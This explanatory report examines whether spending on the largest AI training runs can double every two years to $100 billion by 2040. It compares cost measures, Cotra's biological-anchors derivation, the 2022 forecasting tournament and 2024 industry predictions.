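# Can spending on the largest AI training runs double every two years until 2040 and reach $100 billion?

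## What a training run costs and what a doubling time means

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as a network of units linked by a very large set of numbers, called weights. Computers pass text, images or other data through the network, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers, the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

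Forecasts of AI depend a good deal on how much further that cost can rise. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", her term for AI whose effect on the economy is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. One of her inputs was the most that anyone would spend on computation for a single training run in a given year. She put it at $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, doubling roughly every two years. In her model, the faster this spending grows, the earlier transformative AI arrives. Some people have since argued that her assumption is much too high and others that it is much too low, and they have often meant different things by "cost of training".

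### What the money buys

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pre-training, they train it on an enormous and varied body of data, which takes a great deal of computation. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. A final training run covers both stages for the version that the developer releases, but excludes trial runs, failures and the computing later used to answer users' questions. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

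Most of the money goes on hardware. The arithmetic is done on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that perform many operations at once. The chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and memory, and fast network links join the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) attribute an average of 44% of the hardware and energy cost of final runs to the accelerators, 29% to the rest of the server, 17% to the links between servers and 9% to electricity.

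That split omits the building. Epoch AI more recently estimated that a data centre with one gigawatt of server power typically has a capital cost of $44 billion, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware. The other $14 billion covers the building, mechanical and electrical equipment, construction labour and land, so Cottier and colleagues left out items that make up nearly a third of the cost of a new site.

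The split also excludes staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost, counting their equity, while hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are uncertain because the researchers had to guess how much time each listed contributor spent on the model. OpenAI listed 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4.

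### Why each generation has cost more

Developers have kept enlarging their training runs because larger runs have kept producing better models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, except GPT-5. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether scale or private know-how explains who leads. It finds that higher training compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance differences among the most capable models, in data where compute at the frontier grew roughly 5,000-fold. This helps explain why a company that wants to lead buys more chips, but a pattern in past models does not guarantee that the next hundredfold increase will pay for itself.

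Better methods reduce training costs mostly for developers who are catching up, so matching last year's best model gets cheaper even as building this year's gets more expensive. The same paper finds that away from the frontier, shared and proprietary techniques substantially cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. One inexpensive technique is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs the stronger model first.

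A more serious complication is that, according to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from increasing model size alone. Post-training is part of the final run, so a shift towards it need not lower the run's cost. But the run doesn't include computation at the time of use, and money a developer spends on that is not available for training.

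Spending also grows more slowly than computation, and Cotra's two-year doubling refers only to spending. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the FLOP count rose almost seventyfold on Epoch AI's figures, while the cost in constant 2023 dollars rose only twentyfold, from $2 million to $40 million, because computation became cheaper. More generally, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts annual growth at fivefold for training compute, 3.5-fold for training costs, and about 1.5-fold for the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys. The product of the last two is close to the fivefold growth in compute.

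### Four sums that share one name

The narrowest measure of cost is the amortised cost of the final run, which is the share of the hardware's price that the run uses up, plus energy. Developers use the chips for other work after the run, so charging the full purchase to one model would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues base the share on how quickly chips lose value as better ones appear. At their rate, a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year. Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $800 million and trains on all of it for three months. The cluster loses almost 8% of its value, so the run costs about $62 million before energy. If the cluster is a year old when the run starts, it is worth about $580 million, and the same three months cost about $45 million before energy.

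Any figure of this kind depends on a guess about how soon chips become obsolete. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt American data centre, which spreads capital costs over the assumed life of each asset, owning and operating the site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Assuming the computing equipment lasts three years raises that to about $13 billion, and assuming seven years lowers it to $7 billion. A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip time by the cloud rental price. Cottier and colleagues got figures about twice as high on average this way, but they consider these overestimates because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

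Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware used for the run. The developer, or the cloud company that rents to it, has to raise this money before training can begin, so acquisition cost is the better guide to who can attempt such a run.

R&D compute is all the computing that a developer uses to create models, including final training runs but not the computing that serves users. Before a final run, the developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their computing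 bills, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but final runs took well under half of the spending at all three companies.

The broadest figure is capital expenditure, or capex, which is what a company spends in a year on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets for any purpose. The company that reports the capex may not be the one that trains the model. OpenAI has relied on Microsoft's machines, so the relevant capex for its earlier models appears in Microsoft's accounts.

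The sums can differ widely, as they do for GPT-4. These figures are dated, because OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and later models have cost far more. The capex figure comes from Microsoft's *Cash Flows Statements*, and the rest come from Cottier and colleagues.

| Sum | What it covers for GPT-4 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Hardware used up in the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
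| R&D compute | Hardware used up in experiments and the final run together | $90 million |
| Acquisition cost | Purchase of the hardware for the final run | $800 million |
| Capex | All of Microsoft's additions to property and equipment, year to June 2022 | $23.9 billion |

The highest amount is about 600 times the lowest, a difference too large for estimation error to explain. Cottier and colleagues think their amortised costs for models trained on GPUs could be off by a factor of three or four, which would put GPT-4's between $12 million and $160 million. Their acquisition costs are accurate to within a factor of two, which gives a range of $400 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4 and does not overlap with the first.

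The R&D figure is the least certain in the table. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing went into the experiments for GPT-4, so Cottier and colleagues scaled up the computing for the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a middle value of 2.2, based on evidence from other models and from Meta's computing infrastructure. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was closer to ten. Part of that gap arises because the 2024 ratio compares final runs with the whole company's research rather than with the work for one model, but $90 million may well still be too low. For *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) saw documents in which OpenAI projected spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022. That figure covers every purpose and every model, so it serves as a rough upper limit.

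The choice of cost measure can reverse the conclusion about Cotra's assumption. She was asking about the price of the computation for one run, which is closest to the amortised cost or the rental cost. GPT-4's amortised cost was 4% of the $1 billion she assumed for 2025. Its acquisition cost was 80% of that amount, about three years early, so someone using that measure might conclude that spending was well ahead of her forecast.

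The same mistake is easy to make with current news. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That sum covers a year of computing for the whole company, including serving users, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI is halfway to a $100 billion training run. R&D spending in a company's accounts is also broader than R&D compute, because it includes researchers' pay. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $7.8 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025, with $10.6 billion of the 2025 sum going to Microsoft.

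### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity with a constant doubling time grows by the same factor every year. If *d* is the doubling time in years, then the cost after *t* years is

cost(*t*) = cost(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, each year. Over the fifteen years from 2025 to 2040, it doubles 7.5 times, which multiplies it by 2^7.5, or about 181. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would therefore pass $100 billion in 2038 and reach about $181 billion in 2040.

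Spending reaches $100 billion in 2040 if the doubling time *d* is about 2.26 years. A hundredfold rise takes about 6.64 doublings, because 2^6.64 is about 100, and fifteen years divided by 6.64 is about 2.26. Spending then grows by a factor of 1.36 each year. "Doubling every two years" slightly rounds up the growth rate implied by Cotra's endpoints, which adds $81 billion to the 2040 figure after fifteen years.

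The table compares these two rates with two that researchers have measured: 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2023 (Cottier and colleagues) and 3.5 times a year (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*).

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 times | 2.26 years | 15 years |
| 1.41 times | 2 years | 13.3 years |
| 2.4 times | 9.5 months | 5.3 years |
| 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 3.7 years |

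Small differences in the yearly growth factor greatly change the date when spending reaches $100 billion, while an error in the starting cost changes it less. If the largest run of 2025 cost $500 million rather than $1 billion, every later milestone would come one doubling time later, which is two years on Cotra's path and under seven months if spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year.

If inflation is 2.5% a year, prices rise by about 45% in fifteen years, so a training run that costs $100 billion in 2040 dollars would cost only about $69 billion in 2025 dollars.

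None of these growth rates is guaranteed to last. If the cost of a training run grew from $1 billion by a factor of 2.4 each year for the full fifteen years, it would reach about $500 trillion in 2040, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Growth that fast has to slow down well before 2040, but the cost can still reach $100 billion before Cotra's date if the slowdown comes late enough.

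## 2018 to 2020: how the two-year doubling was derived

When Cotra wrote her report, the best-known estimate of growth in AI training came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). This blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had risen more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold rise over the same period. The post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) and some later discussions use that figure.

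Amodei and Hernandez had measured computation, which a developer can increase by spending more or by waiting for cheaper chips. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Carey (2018) examined what their result meant for budgets. *On AI and Compute* reports his argument that the computation a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the computation in the largest runs, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. Carey concluded that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

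Doubling every 3.5 months multiplies training computation by almost 11 each year. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, cheaper computation accounts for a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, so spending has to grow six- to ninefold a year. At that rate, a $4 million run in 2018 would lead to a run of roughly $200 billion five or six years later. One team in a 2022 forecasting tournament took the same $200 billion figure from the AI Impacts analysis and noted that it exceeded the total budgets of even the biggest companies. Hadshar quotes the team's reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's.

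Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed long before anyone had to raise $200 billion. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the old rate would have produced about ten. *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* reports that researchers who later assembled a larger set of models put the doubling time at about six months. It also repeats Carey's general point that spending on AI cannot far outgrow the economy for many years. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, likewise concluded that developers could not keep up the 2012 to 2018 rate for long. Cotra needed a forecast covering decades, and a measured trend could therefore guide only the first few years of it at most.

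### What spending does in the model

Cotra described *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's view. The report grew out of discussions with Amodei and another technical adviser, Paul Christiano, though she stressed that the conclusions were her own.

Her model compares two quantities in each future year. The first is the computation needed to train a transformative model. She did not know this number, so she spread her probability over six hypotheses, whose central estimates run from about 10^24 FLOP, based on what a human brain computes while growing up, to about 10^41 FLOP, based on the whole of animal evolution. The requirement falls over time as algorithms improve. The second quantity is the largest training run that anyone would buy:

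largest affordable run = willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar

The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of her distribution that lies below this product. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that this gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In the early decades of Cotra's forecast, growth in spending contributes about as much as either cheaper computation or better algorithms. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would contain 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By 2040, spending grows a hundredfold, and the price of computation falls by a factor of 64 because it halves every 2.5 years. The largest affordable run then contains about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Better algorithms also halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis, which reduces it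 by a factor of 20 to 180 over the same period. When Hadshar replaced several of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from the tournament, replacing the doubling time of spending changed the dates the most.

### The starting point: $1 billion in 2025

Cotra relied on the recent trend for the first five years. She noted that reaching $1 billion by 2025 would require spending on the largest run to double about every six months, which she considered consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. A six-month doubling time was already cautious compared with the 2018 figures, in which spending grew six- to ninefold a year and so doubled every four or five months.

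Cotra started from a guess that some company had already completed an unreleased training run costing $2 million to $8 million. Such a run would be two to eight times as large as the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Spending would then have to double seven to nine times to reach $1 billion. At six months per doubling, that takes three and a half to four and a half years, which just fits between mid-2020 and the start of 2025. She also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. If those guesses were right and the pace continued, spending would pass $1 billion in late 2023, more than a year ahead of her forecast. Outsiders could hardly check the guesses, because the runs might never become public.

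Her explanation of why companies would pay is weaker at this level of spending. She argued that short-term excitement about deep learning would give several companies the budget for runs costing "a few hundred million dollars", even if they could show only promising research results or very modest commercial value. That amount is closer to the $300 million that Hadshar reports as her conservative forecast than to $1 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* also judges $1 billion too high. In 2022 Cotra said that a market downturn, which had hit technology companies especially hard, made a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem a little less likely.

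### From cash and credit to $100 billion

For the period after 2025, Cotra stopped extrapolating. She supposed that companies had already worked up to $1 billion runs and now saw a possibility of training a transformative model, which would be an enormous incentive. She then asked how much more a company would be willing and able to spend over the next couple of decades. Hadshar quotes her answer, with page references, as follows.

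She started with the cash that companies held at the end of 2019. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. All four had already invested heavily in AI. Apple, which had over $100 billion, had not, but she could imagine it starting to within five to ten years. In theory, a small number of executives at any of these companies could commit the money, and she thought the largest companies could spend tens of billions fairly quickly on a lucrative enough project.

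Cotra then considered borrowing. The market value of a large technology company tended to be about ten times its cash, or close to $1 trillion. She doubted that a company could borrow much more than its market value, particularly for a single risky venture, but thought it possible to borrow 10% to 50% of that value for a potentially transformative model, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow significantly as a share of the economy over the next 20 years if AI progress continued, which would let them borrow and raise more. She concluded that by about 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.

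Cotra's last step was to estimate the cost of the final training run from the cost of the whole project, which also includes salaries, data, training environments and computation for smaller experiments. Her intuition was that, in the medium term, the total could come to within 2 to 10 times the cost of the final run's computation. Dividing hundreds of billions of dollars by a number in that range gave her about $100 billion for the final run in 2040. She wrote that a rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 "suggests a doubling time of about two years".

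By her own figures, though, a company with $100 billion in cash and a market value of $1 trillion could already have assembled $200 billion to $600 billion in 2020, before any of the growth she expected. Her evidence about resources therefore supports spending of $100 billion much better than it supports the date of 2040. If companies would wait twenty years to spend that much on one project, the reason must be that they were unwilling to do it sooner or that the technology would not justify the expense until then.

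Cotra partly acknowledged this gap in reply to a reader's comments on the draft, saying there was a lot of room for a more detailed projection of what a firm would pay. One could estimate the worldwide gains from a transformative model, the share its developer would capture, and the future size of the leading firm, and then work out how much a rational firm should invest. The $100 billion figure does not come from such a calculation.

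The borrowing is also less certain than the cash. A lender who finances an office block can seize the building if the borrower defaults. A failed training run leaves only used hardware that loses value every year, so a lender would have to rely on the rest of the company's business for repayment. Cotra's range of 10% to 50% allows for some reluctance, but she offers no example of a company borrowing on this scale for one speculative project.

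A company can spend its cash and credit only once. Money that can be spent once is enough for Cotra's model, which does not require anyone to pay the maximum every year. But a company that trained the largest run each year from 2025 to 2040, with the cost rising smoothly from $1 billion to $100 billion, would spend about $375 billion on final runs alone and would need income to match.

### How much the doubling time depends on the endpoints

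Cotra derived the two-year doubling time by drawing a line between two judgements about spending. She did not observe spending double at this rate in any period, and her near-term forecast had it doubling four times as fast until 2025. The rate changes abruptly in that year because she changed her method. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, found her forecast the most informative one available, but he wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made the method less reliable.

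Her ranges for the later steps allow quite different lines. The table shows the results of dividing $200 billion and $500 billion, two readings of "hundreds of billions", by numbers from her range of 2 to 10.

| Cost of the whole project in 2040 | Divided by | Final training run | Doubling time from $1 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 2 | $100 billion | 2.3 years |
| $200 billion | 10 | $20 billion | 3.5 years |
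| $500 billion | 2 | $250 billion | 1.9 years |
| $500 billion | 5 | $100 billion | 2.3 years |
| $500 billion | 10 | $50 billion | 2.7 years |

The cost of the final run varies by a factor of more than twelve, while the doubling time varies by a factor of less than two, so the two-year figure looks more robust than the dollar amounts behind it. A doubling time of "two or three years" is consistent with the largest run of 2040 costing either $20 billion or $250 billion.

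Later evidence on the divisor favours the high end of Cotra's range. The shares that Denain and Wu found for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply that R&D compute cost about 4 to 10 times as much as final runs, excluding salaries. Their figures cover everything a company developed in a year, so the divisor for a single project should be lower. But if it is 10, a project with a $100 billion final run would cost $1 trillion, well above what Cotra thought a company could raise from cash and borrowing at 2019 values.

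Cotra based her 2040 figure of $100 billion on the wealth of companies, so it does not depend on what they spent in 2025. A lower 2025 figure would therefore shorten the doubling time needed to reach $100 billion by 2040, rather than delay the later milestones as it would on a fixed two-year trend. The doubling time would be just under two years if the 2025 figure were halved, and 1.8 years if it were her conservative $300 million. A low 2025 figure is evidence against her 2040 figure only to the extent that it shows companies are less willing to spend than she thought.

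Whether $100 billion is a central estimate depends on companies' incentive to spend it. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objects that assuming a transparent incentive to build a transformative model yields an upper bound, not a median. This objection is weaker within the model, which is meant to estimate whether anyone could afford a transformative run once one came within reach. The reward would then exist, but a company would still have to believe in it before paying, and would lose a large part of its resources if it guessed wrong. The objection is stronger if the figure is read as a forecast of the most expensive run of 2040, because companies would by then have to consider transformative AI a likely enough result of one very large run to justify the spending. If they do not, Cotra's argument gives no estimate of what they would spend.

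### The later ceiling, and two versions of the number

Spending that doubled every two years would eventually exceed the whole economy, so Cotra capped spending on the computation for one run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She chose this level by comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She assumed that this economy would grow by 3% a year, similar to the American average over the previous few decades. In her model, the doubling time lengthens as spending approaches the cap, and after that spending grows only as fast as GDP, doubling about every 23 years.

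The cap has little effect before 2040. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grew 3% a year, 1% of GDP would be about $380 billion in 2040, nearly four times Cotra's figure for that year. If spending doubled every two years without slowing down, it would reach the cap around 2042. The cap matters most in the second half of the century. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* notes that Cotra also limited progress in algorithms and hardware, and that once both reach their limits, after about 45 and 50 years, the largest affordable run grows only with GDP.

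A reader of the draft questioned the use of national GDP, arguing that multinational companies depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. He estimated that a global measure would allow at most two or three more doublings, or four to six years at Cotra's rate. Cotra replied that she had considered using a fraction of world GDP, but had wanted to lower the fraction because she expected coordination to be weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more points of comparison, and said she felt quite uncertain about the choice. The choice does not affect the $100 billion figure, which is well below the cap on either measure.

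Sources differ on the doubling time that Cotra finally used. One public copy of the model's spreadsheet uses 2 years, but Hadshar lists Cotra's figure as 2.5 years while also describing how Cotra arrived at 2. Neither document explains the discrepancy. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's comparison and agreed that it made sense to treat the 2.5 figure as the doubling time from 2025 onwards, so a copying error seems unlikely. The spreadsheet copy may be a template. It gives all six hypotheses equal weight, which Cotra did not do, and Astral Codex Ten warns that the default version does not reflect her findings until the user fills in a table. Doubling every 2.5 years would bring spending to $64 billion in 2040 and past $100 billion in 2041, so it matters little which figure is right.

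The spreadsheet also labels two years as the doubling time at the start of the period, in 2025. If growth starts at that rate and then gradually slows, that may help explain why the 2040 figure is $100 billion rather than the $181 billion that a constant two-year doubling would give.

Alexander thought a cap of 1% of GDP sounded "really high" and tried 0.1%, along with 2% economic growth. With those two changes, the cap would be about $31 billion in 2040 and would not pass $100 billion until the late 2090s. Yet his median date for transformative AI was about 2065, only 13 years later than Cotra's 2052. Among his other changes, he assumed faster progress in algorithms and gave more weight to the hypothesis that requires the least computation, both of which made the date earlier. His experiment shows that one can reject Cotra's spending forecast and still get a date near hers, but it does not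 isolate the effect of spending.

### Who would pay

The cash, borrowing and growth in market value in Cotra's derivation all belong to large technology companies, and governments appear only indirectly, through the megaprojects behind the cap. The suggestion that a rich individual might pay for the run comes from Alexander, who wrote in Astral Codex Ten that by 2040 Google "and maybe a few individual billionaires" could afford a $100 billion training run, though it would take most or all of a billionaire's fortune. He reasoned that the country would be about twice as rich by then, but did not examine how much of their wealth billionaires could turn into cash.

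Private wealth came up in the exchange about GDP, when the same reader remarked that much of the value Microsoft had captured was going to global development, because an owner it had enriched chose to use his money that way. Money for transformative AI might likewise come from a budget for altruism or exploration, and could then exceed what an investor expecting a return would put in. Cotra agreed that spending might differ from the rational amount, but guessed that it was more likely to fall short. Transformative AI could be so profitable that the rational investment would be enormous, and companies might be unable to raise that much.

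## 2022 to 2024: forecasts of much slower and much faster growth

In the four years after Cotra's report, other people's forecasts of the cost of the largest training runs varied widely. In 2022, a group of experienced forecasters expected the largest run of 2050 to cost about $300 million. By 2024, several people in and around the AI industry were talking about $100 billion, or even $1 trillion, before the end of the decade.

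### The 2022 tournament

The low forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts on threats to humanity. They argued in teams and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. One question asked how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Only 31 or 32 of the superforecasters answered it.

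The forecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. From the medians for 2024 and 2050, Hadshar calculated that spending would double every 8.4 years, or grow by less than 9% a year. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $130 million in 2040, when Cotra expected it to cost $100 billion, and would pass $100 billion around 2120. The forecasters expected growth to slow, however. Their median for 2030 was $100 million, which implies that spending would double about every four years until then and about every twelve or thirteen years afterwards.

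Hadshar then put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, leaving Cotra's estimate of the computation required unchanged. The superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly than Cotra did, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years rather than every 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, which offset some of the delay. The table gives the resulting probability that someone could afford to train a transformative model.

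| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters', most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters', median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters', most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Slower growth in spending accounts for the largest part of the forty-year delay. The superforecasters did not predict 2090 themselves. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, defining transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, their median answer was 3.75%. They would probably also have rejected much of the rest of the model.

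The experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, though most led to similar dates. Only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions, and just five or six of them specialised in AI.

### Why the forecasters expected so little

The teams that gave low figures started from the recent cost of training runs and applied a modest multiplier. They were reluctant to trust another extrapolation after the well-known 2018 trend had failed to hold. One team thought the cost had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another noted that on the 2018 trend the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

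They also had reasons to expect growth to stay slow. Meta and Google were cutting costs. DeepMind had found that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text used to train them. One team concluded that a shortage of text would limit both the size of models and the computation used to train them. It expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, the model DeepMind had built to test its finding. The same team thought that after 2030, cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models would offset the growing complexity of AI systems. Others suggested that developers would build systems from separately trained parts, so total spending could rise a lot while each training run stayed small.

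The text shortage was a serious argument in 2022, but it is weaker support for the forecast than it seems, because developers can spend more computation on the same text, train on images and video, or generate artificial data. Cheaper chips may reduce the cost of a given model, but developers may use the saving to train a bigger one, as they had done for the previous decade.

Forecasters who gave higher figures considered how much someone might be able to pay. They cited company budgets, competition between rich firms, rivalry between China and the United States, and a public project on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. One forecast allowed for extremely large sums because AI might make the economy grow explosively.

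### How the low forecasts fared

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two months before the tournament closed, at an amortised cost of roughly $40 million. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was probably already too low while they were still revising it, though few people outside OpenAI could have known that.

In August 2022, Cotra wrote that she doubted there would be a billion-dollar training run by 2025, but in the same update she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She had also come to expect that a dollar would buy almost ten times as much computation in 2025 as she had originally estimated, so $100 million would buy about as much as she had first expected from $1 billion.

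Hadshar, who had worked with the tournament's organisers, published her own view separately. She thought Cotra's forecast for 2025 was a bit too high and the superforecasters' was much too low. She guessed that the largest run by 2025 would cost $650 million, a somewhat arbitrary midpoint between Cotra's conservative and central figures. For later years, she lengthened Cotra's doubling time to three years and gave the tournament's almost no weight, because its forecasters had been so wrong about the near term. With those inputs, the largest run would cost about $21 billion in 2040 and reach $100 billion around 2047. Her full set of inputs still gave a 53% chance that someone could afford a transformative model by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%, because she expected algorithms to improve faster.

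Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had predicted hundred-million-dollar runs in 2021, was much harsher. He said he was baffled that even the most aggressive forecasts put the largest run at $70 million in 2025 and $140 million in 2032, but later apologised for getting those figures wrong. He had misread a label in Hadshar's table and extended a growth rate that Hadshar had calculated but the forecasters had never stated. The aggressive forecast for 2030 was $250 million. He still thought this was too low, and pointed out that the median forecast for 2030, $100 million, was not much more than one run had already cost.

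One reader replied that the forecasters had made their predictions before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and before any solid information about GPT-4. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. A single training run at the corrected "most aggressive" figure for 2030 would have used only half of that computing. His criticism still holds after the correction, but the label "most aggressive" was misleading. In Hadshar's comparison it refers to the median of the forecasters' 95th percentiles, so roughly half of them gave a higher 95th percentile.

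Kokotajlo's larger complaint was that the exercise left out the most important input, the amount of computation a transformative model needs. With his preferred distribution for that input, Cotra's model gave a median date of about 2030. But the tournament's spending forecast would have delayed his date too, because in that forecast spending almost stops growing.

The tournament's other forecasts about AI were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. It reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, while specialists gave 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the participants' combined forecasts did no better than extending the existing trend, which gives some support to people who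 extrapolate. But the same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

### The forecasts of 2024

Dario Amodei, who had helped to measure the 2018 trend and by then ran the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known predictions of rapid growth. He made the first in 2023, when he told the investment firm a16z that the most expensive models cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two. He expected several developers to carry out training runs costing around $1 billion in 2024, followed by runs costing several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025.

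In 2024 Dario Amodei told the journalist Ezra Klein, as The Decoder reports, that current models still cost about $100 million but that those in training were closer to $1 billion. He now expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. He went further in an interview that Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024) dates to 26 June. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* quotes him as saying that training costs would go to "ten or a hundred billion" in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027". He was again talking about runs, and this is the clearest prediction of a $100 billion run from anyone in a position to order one, though a $10 billion run in 2027 would also satisfy it.

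Later that year he gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a more careful sequence. According to Data Center Dynamics, he put the leading developers' models at roughly $1 billion, within a factor of three. He expected a few billion dollars in 2025, possibly more than $10 billion in 2026, and an ambition to build "$100 billion dollar clusters" by 2027. He began with models and ended with clusters, which are the groups of linked machines that models train on. If a three-month run uses up about 8% of the hardware's value, as in the earlier example, a run on a $100 billion cluster costs about $8 billion before energy. So the apparent tenfold jump between 2026 and 2027 might involve no increase in the cost of a run.

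Amodei's near-term figures deserve more weight than his later ones. He knew what his own company was training, so he was partly reporting, while the forecasters of 2022 had to guess. But he also led a company that needed investors to believe in large training runs, and within about a year his date for a $10 billion training run slipped from "perhaps" 2025 to 2026.

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it a mistake to quote the rental cost of a three-month run, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months. A developer also needs the machines for experiments, failed runs and other models. He estimated the price of the GPT-4 cluster at $500 million and projected the prices of its successors. The right-hand column applies the 8% rule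 to his figures and excludes energy.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest training cluster | Three-month run on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $500 million | about $40 million |
| 2024 | billions of dollars | $80 million to $800 million |
| 2026 | tens of billions | $800 million to $8 billion |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | $8 billion to $80 billion |
| 2030 | $1 trillion or more | $80 billion or more |

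The conversion is rough, since buildings and power plants last longer than chips and a longer run would use up more of the hardware. But it suggests that Cotra's $100 billion run is comparable to Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster rather than his $100 billion one. His forecast still reaches that scale about ten years before hers.

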